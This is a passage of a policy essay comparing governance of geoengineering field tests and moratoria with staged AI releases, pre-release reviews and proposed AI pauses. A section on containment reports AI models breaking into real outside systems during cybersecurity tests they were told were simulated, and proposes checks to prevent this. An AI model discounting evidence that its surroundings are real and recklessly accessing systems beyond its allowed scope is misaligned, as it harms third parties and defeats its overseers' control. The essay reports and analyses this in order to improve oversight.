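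The patent gave outsiders a reason to wonder whether the team would be candid about a disappointing result, though it did not make the water more dangerous. None of the five criteria, as Jinnah and Dove describe them, covered financial interests, so the team could have met them all without mentioning the patent.

### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

In 2014, researchers at Harvard University proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, into the stratosphere, and instruments would measure how the air's chemistry changed. Talati points out that an ordinary plane flight releases more material than that.

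Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, with Talati as a member. According to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, its job was to advise the university and the researchers on whether the experiment could proceed and under what conditions. The committee had no model to copy, so it designed a four-part review covering finance, scientific merit, law and engagement with society.

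Before releasing any particles, the researchers wanted to check that the balloon and its equipment worked. They planned a flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. In February the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel it. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology itself "entails risks of catastrophic consequences". Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter re SCoPEx to Swedish government* (2021) pointed out that the flight's stated purpose was to prepare for a release of particles later that year.

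By the end of March, Harvard and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation had jointly decided not to fly in 2021, according to the *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*. Talati adds that the advisory committee's recommendations contributed to the decision. The researchers suspended the project in 2023, and in March 2024 its principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, announced that he was no longer pursuing it. The Saami objection had stopped the test flight, but Keutsch gave a broader reason for ending the experiment. He told a reporter, in an article carried by Scientific American, that it was time to focus on other avenues of research.

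According to *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the council objected both to the lack of consultation and to any development of solar geoengineering anywhere. Earlier consultation might have resolved the first objection, but only abandoning the research would have resolved the second. Researchers have to decide before they consult people what they will do if the answer is no.

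People disagree about how much weight such a refusal should carry. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) notes that Indigenous peoples are among those most vulnerable to climate change and to any side effects of geoengineering, so the council was defending people with a great deal at stake. Supporters of the research could reply that people in much hotter countries also have a stake, and that a refusal in Sweden deprives them of knowledge they might want. That is a reason to ask those people too, but it doesn't justify flying from Saami land without asking the Saami.

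Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, thinks Harvard set it up too late. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, she writes that outsiders saw it as an afterthought, or even as a way to justify the project. The committee could not influence choices the researchers had already made. The two groups also struggled over who should lead the public engagement, which never took place.

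### Alameda: salt spray and a surprised mayor

In 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier at Alameda, California. They wanted to test their sprayers and measure the size and spread of the particles, as a step towards marine cloud brightening. The plan allowed for just under 100 tons of salt a year. That was far more material than SPICE or SCoPEx would have released, but waves already put sea salt into the air all along the coast.

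The organisers checked that they were complying with the law, but they did not set up a review committee or consult the town beforehand. They launched their public engagement campaign only after the experiment had started and the press had reported it. Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft first learned of it from a *New York Times* article, according to a reaction published by SRM360. The city council paused the experiment and then stopped it, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. According to the same reaction, a small group had been discussing plans for something bigger. Residents who heard about those plans had reason to ask whether more was planned than a harmless test.

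Researchers could draw opposite conclusions about openness from Alameda and SCoPEx. Harvard announced its plans for SCoPEx early, which gave opponents time to organise, and one of the project's lead investigators has said that if the team did it again, "we won't be open in the same way". At Alameda, people objected to the secrecy, but a test that stays secret causes no scandal. Talati notes that the company Stardust had attracted little attention until recently, although its outdoor work had no outside oversight. Bedsworth fears that more researchers will choose secrecy unless open projects have a predictable route to approval.

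### ARIA's five experiments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has tried to provide such a route. Its £56.8 million programme supports 22 projects, five of which include outdoor experiments. The table draws on ARIA's programme page, *Exploring Climate Cooling*, and a status report there by the programme's director, Symes (2026).

| Experiment | Size | Latest reported status |
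|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice, Arctic Canada | 0.1 square km at first, growing to between 0.5 and 1 if communities agree | Under way since January 2026 |
| Seawater spray, Great Barrier Reef | Small sprays whose effects fade within 24 hours | Continues an existing Australian programme, with more outdoor work planned |
| Seawater spray, UK | Bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | No site; not before 2028, and only with further funding |
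| Electrically charged fog, UK | About the size of a football field | No site; equipment tests due in winter 2026, fog tests in winter 2027 if approved |
| Mineral dusts in the stratosphere | Milligrams, carried up in a container and brought back | Choosing a site |

A team must complete five phases. It identifies possible sites, then consults local people while independent assessors examine the environmental and legal risks. ARIA and an oversight committee then scrutinise the plan. If ARIA's chief executive approves it, the experiment begins under continuous monitoring. Afterwards, the team reports its findings to the community. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* adds that an experiment is put on hold if it lacks local support.

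Two of ARIA's rules address earlier disputes. The first requires the effects of every experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, which makes it harder to describe a test as the start of a deployment. The second requires every team to publish its data and let others use its patents free of charge for research. This would have removed some of the suspicion around SPICE, though it still allows teams to take out patents.

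The sea-ice experiment was the first to go through the process. Workers drill through the ice in winter and pump seawater onto the surface, where it freezes. A thicker, brighter sheet should reflect more sunlight and last longer into summer. On 9 December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the experiment, provided that ARIA confirmed it was legal and the teams continued to work with nearby communities.

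The committee also asked ARIA to seek consent from two bodies that represent Inuit more widely, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, because the test could set a precedent for larger ones. The organisations running it had published ambitions to work on much more than a square kilometre of ice. One of them, the company Real Ice, says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice. The committee suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the test if the two bodies had not consented by the start date.

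Nine days later the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the money. In his reply, ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he accepted most of the advice. He was satisfied that the two local communities had consented. He told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the wider Inuit bodies before the experiments started, with the aim of building their consent over time. ARIA could therefore start without those bodies' agreement.

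Gur's position is defensible because the people who live beside the ice had agreed and the physical effects would stay local. But the committee was worried about what the test might lead to, and a village cannot consent to that on behalf of the whole Arctic. Postponement was also unattractive because the experiment was due to start in January and water freezes onto the ice only in winter. For a delay to be a realistic option, a committee needs to see the plan several months earlier.

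Real Ice's chief executive told Mongabay that by the end of May 2026 the treated ice was 50 centimetres thicker than the ice around it (*In the Canadian Arctic, an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice*, 2026). It was also more reflective, and he said that treated ice had lasted better in each of the past three summers. But in a 2025 review, polar scientists argued that such methods are "simply not feasible" at a scale that would protect the Arctic's sea ice. The team had thickened about a quarter of its one-square-kilometre site, and success there does not show that the method is feasible at that larger scale.

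ARIA's procedure probably helped this test go ahead when the others stopped. But Real Ice had also worked in the community since 2023, and local people hunt and travel on the ice it wants to preserve. A stratospheric test offers people nearby no comparable benefit. ARIA's system will face a harder trial when a team proposes a site in Britain.

### Who could stop each test

None of the review committees in these cases could stop a test on its own authority.

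| Test | Who advised | Who could refuse money, a site or permission | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Stage-gate panel | Research councils | The project leader cancelled |
| SCoPEx | Harvard's advisory committee | Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation | Those two dropped the 2021 flight; Keutsch later ended the project |
| Alameda | No special panel | The city council | The city council stopped it |
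| ARIA's sea-ice test | Oversight committee | ARIA's chief executive and Nunavut's permitting bodies | The chief executive approved |

An advisory committee can still have influence if it can speak in public. ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and has to explain any disagreement. Members are free to criticise the decision afterwards. A binding veto would give the committee more power, but it would move the decision from someone who answers to Parliament to experts who do not.

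Another weakness, which a veto would not fix, is that the committee judges the documents the teams submit and states that it trusts those documents to be complete and true. It also leaves the question of legality to others, and Gur ordered an independent assessment of that question.

Behind these committees stand two sets of general principles. The Oxford Principles of 2009, which came out of work for a House of Commons committee, have shaped nearly every later assessment. They ask that

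- governments regulate geoengineering as a public good
- the public take part in decisions
- researchers disclose their plans and publish their results
- independent assessors examine the impacts
- rules for deployment exist before anyone deploys.

The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published an ethical framework for research on climate intervention in 2024. Talati finds the same themes in both documents: transparency, public engagement, scientific merit, justice and informed decisions. Neither document gives anyone the power to stop a project, and neither settles practical questions, such as how many residents have to object before a team moves elsewhere.

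Harvard's committee had to work out its own answers. Its members argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that standard rules set in advance would reduce the tensions they met. In early 2026 four organisations, including DSG and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), announced a platform meant to supply such rules. DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance platform* describes it as voluntary, and E&E News' *Geoengineering gets a road map* reports that it is due to offer standard ways to review, disclose and oversee projects. According to the AGU announcement, the official launch was planned for July, and ARIA would work towards being the first institution to adopt the rules.

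Funders can give a voluntary code force by refusing money to anyone who ignores it, so ARIA's support matters more than a long list of researchers' signatures. But a company with private investors can still decline to take part.

### When a test is large enough to be a deployment

Small tests, however well governed, leave the biggest questions open. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues made an earlier version of McKinnon's point that the last field test would be deployment itself in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), and gave two reasons for it. First, the climate varies so much naturally that only a large, lasting intervention would have a detectable effect. Second, researchers can study the droplet growth that weakens large programmes only by adding sulphur dioxide to an existing droplet layer, and winds would spread that layer around the world.

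A rough calculation shows the problem with natural variation. Suppose that the global average temperature varies from year to year by σ, and that researchers compare n years with the particles to n years without. They can be fairly confident of having seen a cooling of ΔT only if it is at least twice the uncertainty in that comparison, which requires

n = 8σ² / ΔT²

If temperature varies by 0.1°C from year to year (σ), a cooling of 0.2°C takes about two years to detect, 0.1°C takes eight and 0.02°C takes two hundred. These estimates treat each year as independent and ignore the slow response of the oceans and continuing greenhouse warming, so the real times would be longer. Changes in regional rainfall are harder to detect. Where rainfall varies by 15% from year to year, a lasting change of 3% would take two centuries to detect, so farmers could live with the damage and never be able to prove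 its cause.

By the Royal Society's figures, cooling the planet by 0.2°C would take about 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly a billion times the mass that SCoPEx would have released. A test of that size would affect everyone on Earth and would politically be a deployment. However, the cooling would still be below Parker and Irvine's 0.4°C threshold, so the programme might be large enough to show that it cools the planet and small enough to abandon.

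Advocates of small tests reply that much of the uncertainty is about particles and processes. A small test can show whether a sprayer produces droplets of the right size. A mineral that degrades after three weeks in the stratosphere is a poor candidate, and ARIA can discover that by testing a few milligrams. *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* argues for controlled releases. Volcanoes and ship tracks are imperfect guides to deliberate cooling, and modellers cannot easily check their simulations without real measurements.

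Both sides are right about different questions. Small tests are good at ruling out a method, and they improve the models that researchers must use for anything larger, but they cannot establish that a global programme would be safe. This limit matters when people report a success, because "the particles behaved as expected" can easily become "the tests went well" by the time it reaches a government.

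DSG wants separate rules for research and deployment, with different people in charge of each. That separation may be hard to maintain. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. None of the three groups agreed on a way to govern aerosol injection. Players representing states used the lack of an agreed boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A limit on an experiment's size and duration, like ARIA's 24-hour rule, is easier to check than a promise about its purpose.

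### What restricted AI releases can test

AI companies also release systems in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

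The comparison with a geoengineering test is an inference. Glasswing's purpose was to give defenders a head start. As a test, it could show what the model did when used by organisations that wanted to protect their systems, but it could show much less about what uses the wider public might devise. Outside experts had limited means of checking the results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which had to rely on public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

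Reviewers need access before a release to affect it. According to Lawfare, a US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government did have the power to stop a model, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 that month showed, but it used that power after customers had gained access. Using it at an agreed checkpoint before launch would not have disrupted anyone's work.

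Thirty days of testing can also miss rare failures. As in the calculation of a cooling programme's yearly risk, a system that fails in 3/n of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure. Suppose the invented benefits office lets its AI decide 50 claims a day for 60 days and finds no urgent claim wrongly refused. Even after 3,000 claims, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand. At full volume, the office would then wrongly refuse about one urgent claim a day.

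More testing can reveal rare failures, but a small trial, however long, will not show effects that depend on how many people use the system.

A trial at one site can't show what happens when a whole sector depends on an AI system. If an X-ray-reading system fails during a trial at one hospital, the hospital can send its scans to radiologists elsewhere. Once every hospital uses the system and has cut its radiology staff, there is nowhere to send them, so the trial would have tested a fallback that no longer exists.

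People also adapt to a widely used system. While the AI decides one claim in twenty, hardly anyone has a reason to study it. When it decides them all, advice websites will recommend the wording that gets a claim approved, and claimants will use their own AI systems to fill in the forms. The office's AI will then have to decide claims unlike those in the trial. The number of possible interactions between AI systems also grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million.

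AI deployers can compare places that use a system with places that don't, which is harder for anyone testing aerosols because there is only one planet. A government with forty benefits offices, for example, could choose twenty at random to use the AI and compare them with the rest. This would separate the system's effects from those of a recession or a new law. The comparison becomes less reliable if claimants in one town copy wording that worked in another. To detect that sort of spillover, the government would have to introduce the system throughout some regions and keep it out of others. A test that large could do serious harm, so it needs an expiry date and staff who can take the work back.

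### Checking that a contained test is contained

Both fields treat a contained test as the safe first stage, which is reasonable only if the test stays contained. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

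In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported, so the problem is not limited to one laboratory.

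These tests had in effect become outdoor experiments, although nobody had decided to hold one. The owners of the affected systems had no more say than the residents of Alameda. The AI tests were also harder to contain, because an agent with an unexpected connection can reach a computer on another continent, while SPICE's water could not have travelled far from the hose.

A written statement that the test environment is isolated is poor evidence that it is. Before each run, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach the outside world from within it, because a change in settings can invalidate an earlier check. The test also needs a record of all outgoing traffic and a person with the authority to cut the connection. The model's judgement about whether its surroundings are real should not count as a safeguard.

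An independent check is worthwhile for a laboratory that tests often. If one test environment in a hundred has an open connection, a laboratory that builds 200 of them has an 87% chance of at least one such fault. A check that catches nine faults in ten reduces that chance to about 18%, which is still high enough to justify a plan for warning the owners of any system that a model might reach.

### Stage gates for an AI deployment

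The four geoengineering cases suggest questions that a purely technical review of an AI system would miss. People in the trial should know if the supplier hopes to sell the system nationwide. Reviewers should know who will own the data and who will profit if the trial succeeds. The organisation has to say what it will do if the people affected refuse, and it should bring in the reviewers while they can still change the design.

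The table applies these points to a system that makes decisions about people, such as the one in the benefits office. It is inferred from the cases, not taken from a published standard. Before each stage begins, the organisation should write down the condition for passing its gate, because a manager who has spent a year on a trial will be inclined to find the results good enough. It should also name one person who can refuse the money or the connection for the next stage, and publish the reviewer's advice along with any reason for rejecting it. A project that fails a gate goes back a stage or ends.

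| Stage | Question answered | Reviewer | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, offline | Does the system reach correct decisions where the answer is known? | Experienced staff with no part in the purchase | It makes no more serious errors than staff do, overall or for any group of claimants |
| Contained test | What does it do under attack or when it acts unsupervised? | An outside security team with full access | The team has tried and failed to reach live systems from inside, before every run |
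| Silent running beside staff | Does it cope with today's cases when nobody acts on its answers? | An independent statistician | The number of cases is large enough to reveal the failure rate that the office has agreed not to exceed |
| Restricted live use, such as 50 claims a day | How do staff and claimants behave when the decisions count? | A panel that includes claimants and has no financial tie to the supplier | Claimants know about the trial and can ask for a human decision, and the fallback has passed a drill |
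| Whole regions, with others for comparison | What changes when everyone nearby uses it? | A public auditor who can see data from both sets of regions | Staff in the trial regions can still take the work back within the notice period |
| General use | Do the benefits still justify the dependence? | A regulator with the power to order a phase-out | Permission expires on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it |
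| Publishing the weights, if anyone proposes it | Would every plausible use be acceptable with no possibility of recall? | An outside body that can refuse, including people whom misuse could harm | No later gate exists, so any serious doubt means keeping the model on its owner's servers |

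## Deciding whether to adopt a moratorium and how to word it

A stage gate can stop a single project. A moratorium suspends a whole kind of activity until stated conditions are met, and a permanent ban has no such conditions. Governments have been writing restrictions on geoengineering since 2008. Most have no legal force, and the few that do mainly forbid things nobody was doing. Their wording is still useful to anyone drafting a pause on AI, because proposals for such a pause tend to have the same gaps.

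### The 2010 decision, phrase by phrase

The most often cited restriction on geoengineering dates from 2010, when the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a paragraph on the subject. Nearly every country belongs to this UN treaty, but the United States does not. CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the paragraph, which states that governments should prevent any climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until the science is good enough to justify it and the environmental, social and economic risks have been properly considered.

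The Parties only invited governments "to consider the guidance", according to national circumstances. A government that considered the guidance and then did not follow it would have broken no rule. People on all sides still call this a moratorium.

The definition is very broad. It covers any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or increases the uptake of carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. It excludes only the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. Read literally, it covers both a fleet of aircraft releasing sulphur and a huge tree-planting scheme. The Parties meant to use it only until they had a more precise one.

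Research is exempt if it is small, takes place "in a controlled setting", is needed to gather specific data and has passed a thorough assessment beforehand. The paragraph doesn't define "small", and a controlled setting could be a laboratory or a well-run field test. Britain and Canada are both Parties, yet ARIA's sea-ice experiment went ahead in Canada with British public money. Officials in both countries either take the looser reading or think that a patch of thicker ice doesn't affect biodiversity, and the wording allows both positions.

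Nobody is responsible for deciding when the science is adequate. The role of regulation is also unclear, because the restriction applies "in the absence of" effective global controls. On one reading, such controls would end the moratorium even if the science were still inadequate.

According to CBD records, the Parties added in 2012 that the precautionary approach and customary law would still be an "incomplete basis" for regulating geoengineering globally. They also asked governments to report what they had done about the 2010 paragraph. The secretariat requested these reports in 2013 and 2015, and five countries replied: Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia. In a 2016 decision, reproduced in *climate related geoengineering* on InforMEA, a UN treaty portal, the Parties noted the poor response and called for more research into the effects on biodiversity.

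The wording became firmer in the CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024), a decision adopted on 1 November. *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by ETC Group, a campaign group that opposes geoengineering, reports that the Parties reaffirmed the moratorium by consensus and urged one another to implement it. This is stronger than an invitation to consider guidance, but it is still not binding.

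Campaigners wanted the next meeting, in Yerevan, to reinforce the precautionary approach. According to Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, no Party took up their proposals, and a draft of October 2025 only recalled the earlier decisions in its preamble. Countries started from that draft, which would have left the moratorium as strict as it was. The meeting closed on 31 October 2026 after they had agreed all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

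### A binding amendment that is not in force

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, comes closer to binding international law. *Marine geoengineering*, from the UN's shipping agency (IMO), reports that the Parties resolved in 2008 to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. They adopted a framework in 2010 for judging which projects qualify, and an amendment in 2013 that would make such rules binding.

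The amendment's operative article restricts only the activities on a list, although IMO summarises the amendment as a ban on all marine geoengineering apart from listed research. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed, and a government may permit it only for research. The Parties can add methods to the list, and according to IMO they were still discussing draft definitions of other techniques in 2025. Until they add cloud brightening, the amendment would not restrict it. Aircraft releasing particles 20 km up would be outside the amendment altogether.

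Britain was the first state to accept the amendment, as IMO announced, but few have followed. An amendment takes effect sixty days after two-thirds of the Parties have accepted it, and only for those Parties, as University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains for an earlier change to the same treaty. With more than 50 Parties, that means over thirty acceptances. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that countries were reminded that the amendment needed more acceptances. They were drawing up a work plan to bring it into force twelve years after adopting it.

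### Two failed attempts to commission a study

Governments have also failed twice to agree on a much more modest step, an assessment of the science and possible governance of geoengineering. Switzerland proposed one in 2019 at the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet on environmental policy. The proposal failed against persistent opposition from the United States and Saudi Arabia, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*.

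Switzerland tried again in 2024, this time with Monaco. Their original draft would have set up an expert group to report on the uses, risks and ethics of solar geoengineering. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that they withdrew it amid worries about health and environmental risks and about excusing big polluters. Neither resolution would have restricted anything. Some governments opposed even a report because they thought it would make the technology look respectable, while others wanted no new international oversight.

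### National bans and proposals

Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after the company Make Sunsets released balloons there without permission. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025. The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended an EU-wide moratorium in December 2024.

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement would go furthest. Governments that joined would promise to end public funding, outdoor experiments and patents for the technology, never to deploy it, and to oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions. It is still a proposal, and states have no treaty to sign. More than 500 academics had signed its open letter by 2024. Jinnah and Dove also list a 2023 call for non-use from African environment ministers and a European Parliament resolution from the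 same year.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers | Exemptions | What would end it | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD decision, 2010 | Guidance | Large-scale solar geoengineering and carbon removal that may affect biodiversity | Small, controlled, assessed research | Adequate science and weighing of risks, with no named judge | Often cited; five countries answered requests for reports |
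| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Binding on states that accept it, once in force | Listed activities at sea, so far only ocean fertilisation | Legitimate research with a permit | A change to the list | None as binding law |
| Mexico, 2023 | Government announcement | Solar geoengineering experiments in Mexico | None announced | Nothing stated | The company moved its launches to the United States |
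| Tennessee, 2024 | State law | Releases meant to affect temperature, weather or sunlight | None for research | Repeal | No known programme to stop |
| EU science advisers, 2024 | Advice | Use of solar geoengineering to offset warming | Responsible research | Review of the evidence every 5 to 10 years | None of its own |
| Florida, 2025 | State law, with fines of up to $100,000 | Much the same as Tennessee's, plus reporting by airports | None for research | Repeal | No known programme to stop |
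| Non-Use Agreement, 2022 | Proposal | Public funding, outdoor tests, patents, deployment, institutional support | General climate and atmospheric research | Nothing | Political support only |

The two state laws carry real penalties, but part of the pressure for them came from people who believe that ordinary aircraft trails are secret spraying. Tennessee's law bans releases based on their purpose. A power station may emit sulphur dioxide as a by-product, but a person who releases the same gas to dim the sun breaks the law. A purpose test is easy to write, but a company can get around it by saying that it is only studying clouds, which makes enforcement hard.

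### The case for non-use

Supporters of non-use argue that existing institutions could not govern a planetary programme fairly. Countries would want different temperatures, but the programme would have a single global setting. The states able to fly the necessary aircraft are those that international bodies find hardest to overrule, so the people most exposed to a mistake would have the least say.

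The two failures at the UN Environment Assembly support this, since governments that can't agree to commission a report are unlikely to agree on a temperature. Non-use takes much less cooperation, because each state can police its own territory and nobody has to choose a temperature. An opponent can still object that the same governments would have to agree on non-use. This objection is stronger when a state wants to deploy, because that state would not join.

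The other main argument is about precaution. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises an article by lawyers, social scientists and natural scientists, led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. They say precaution ordinarily means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. But they argue that any programme able to supply that evidence for solar geoengineering would impose the risks under study. Since nobody could safely meet the condition for lifting a moratorium, they conclude that precaution requires states not to develop the technology at all.

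They also blame major assessments for four misconceptions:

- that more research can solve problems that are not really gaps in knowledge
- that precaution permits experiments
- that asking for restrictions silences debate
- that taking part in research governance is a substitute for the power to decide.

They find all four misconceptions in a May 2026 working paper by the UN Environment Programme, which concluded that the technology is unviable for now but recommended further research under global oversight. ARIA's sea-ice test, which could start without the agreement of the wider Inuit bodies, illustrates the last misconception.

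Warming is dangerous too, so precaution might favour having a way to limit it. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that states have agreed on 1.5°C as their primary goal, that a large overshoot is a failure to meet it, and that artificial cooling would add an intervention on top of that failure. This may be right as law, but people in a world that has missed the goal would still have to decide whether masking some of the heat was better than suffering it. The article's other reasons bear on that choice more directly: models can't reliably predict how the cooling would shift rainfall, and later generations would inherit a dependence on it.

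The claim about evidence is strong for the global climate response but weaker for the questions that small tests can answer about particles and sprayers.

### The case against, and what followed the restrictions

Opponents of non-use predict that it would block open research, fail to stop private or secret work, and deprive later governments of evidence they need. These predictions can be partly tested against what has happened since 2010.

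Open research continued under the CBD decision. Jinnah and Dove date a major project for comparing geoengineering simulations to 2010, the year of the decision, and several national assessments followed. The outdoor tests that collapsed did so over patents, consultation and local consent. But this evidence comes from a non-binding moratorium with a research exemption, so it may not apply to the Non-Use Agreement, which would not exempt outdoor tests. The CBD decision may also have discouraged funders, although funding was small both before and after 2010.

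The prediction about private work has been more accurate. Stardust raised its $60 million while the CBD moratorium was nominally in place, and Make Sunsets responded to Mexico's announcement by launching elsewhere. Supporters of non-use can fairly blame these failures on weak or local rules. Their proposal would forbid outdoor experiments and patents regardless of who paid for them, but its funding rule covers only public money, so a company could continue laboratory work while university groups closed. Secret work is harder to judge because, if it stays secret, there is no public record of it.

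A moratorium would reduce the evidence available, but by less than opponents suggest. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would leave general atmospheric and climate research unrestricted, so scientists could still observe the stratosphere and study volcanoes. However, they could not run tests that compare materials and sprayers. If a government later started a programme in a panic, it would have to use whatever someone had developed in private.

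Much of this disagreement comes down to two quantities. Let p be the chance that somebody deploys the technology and h the average net harm if they do, with 0 for a world without the research and 1 for a world with it. On this measure, research is worthwhile if

p₁ × h₁ < p₀ × h₀

Research that reduced the harm of a deployment by 30% would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of deployment by more than 43%, for example from 10% to 15%. Research advocates expect research to reduce the harm a lot and barely change the chance of deployment, while the non-use camp expects the reverse. Nobody has measured either effect. People who think deployment might do more good than harm would also reject the formula, because they could welcome a higher chance of deployment.

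### Forbid the large, permit the tiny

In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013), Parson and Keith proposed two thresholds as a way around the argument. Both are based on radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre, averaged over the globe and the year.

- Above 0.01 watts per square metre, governments would declare a moratorium.
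- Below 0.000001 (one millionth), research could go ahead under ordinary environmental rules.
- Anything in between would need further review.

One watt per square metre eventually changes the global temperature by about 0.8°C, so the upper threshold corresponds to about 0.008°C. Detecting a cooling that small would take more than a thousand years by the method in the previous section. Scaling down the Royal Society's figure of 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year per degree gives about 80,000 tonnes a year at the upper threshold and about 8 tonnes at the lower one. SCoPEx would have released only a few kilograms, far below both.

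The proposal avoids several faults of the CBD paragraph. It replaces "small scale" with a number, and it lets a government act against large interventions without first settling every question about research. Because the limit is set on forcing, which is a measure of the effect itself, the same limit applies to sulphur, chalk or a method nobody has invented yet.

However, global averages can hide local harm. A test could stay below the lower threshold while reducing sunlight by 100 watts per square metre for a day over 1,800 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Greater London. That reduction is more than a quarter of the average sunlight that reaches the Earth. A usable rule would also need a local limit.

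The thresholds also apply regardless of motive, so a commercial balloon would be allowed if it carried little enough material. The Saami Council's objection to SCoPEx was not about the mass of chalk, so a lower limit would not have satisfied the Council. Supporters of non-use might add that once a limit is set, people can raise it gradually.

### AI pauses by the same criteria

The comparison with AI from here on is an inference, since none of the geoengineering sources makes it.

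In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter had no legal force and did not explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful". The signatories wanted laboratories to write shared safety rules during the pause, but the minimum length was six months whether or not the rules were finished. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

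The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the date with conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. It is structured much like the 2010 CBD decision and has a similar main weakness, in that nobody is responsible for deciding whether a consensus exists. Developers also can't be sure before a training run whether it will cross the line, so a law based on the statement would need to measure something else.

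On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to halt further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A court order would have the legal force that the two open letters lacked. But it would bind only the five defendants, leaving their competitors free to continue, and a judge would have to write the exemptions and the conditions for lifting the halt from the evidence in one case.

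Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for the regulator to justify a block.
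- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is the closest to a moratorium, because the answer is no until the regulator says yes, one model at a time.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a limit written for today's models would first apply to their successors.

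The Amsterdam argument about precaution applies to AI more strongly in some cases than in others. It depends on the premise that only deployment can supply the evidence, which is often untrue of AI because a laboratory can learn a great deal about a model from contained tests. The premise is nearly true for the effects of mass use. The argument is strongest for publishing weights, because nobody can run a reversible trial of that.

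### Is there a radiative forcing for AI?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual candidate for defining which models a moratorium covers. Lawmakers already use it to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a 2025 California law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and few companies supply advanced chips, which makes large training runs easier to detect than small ones.

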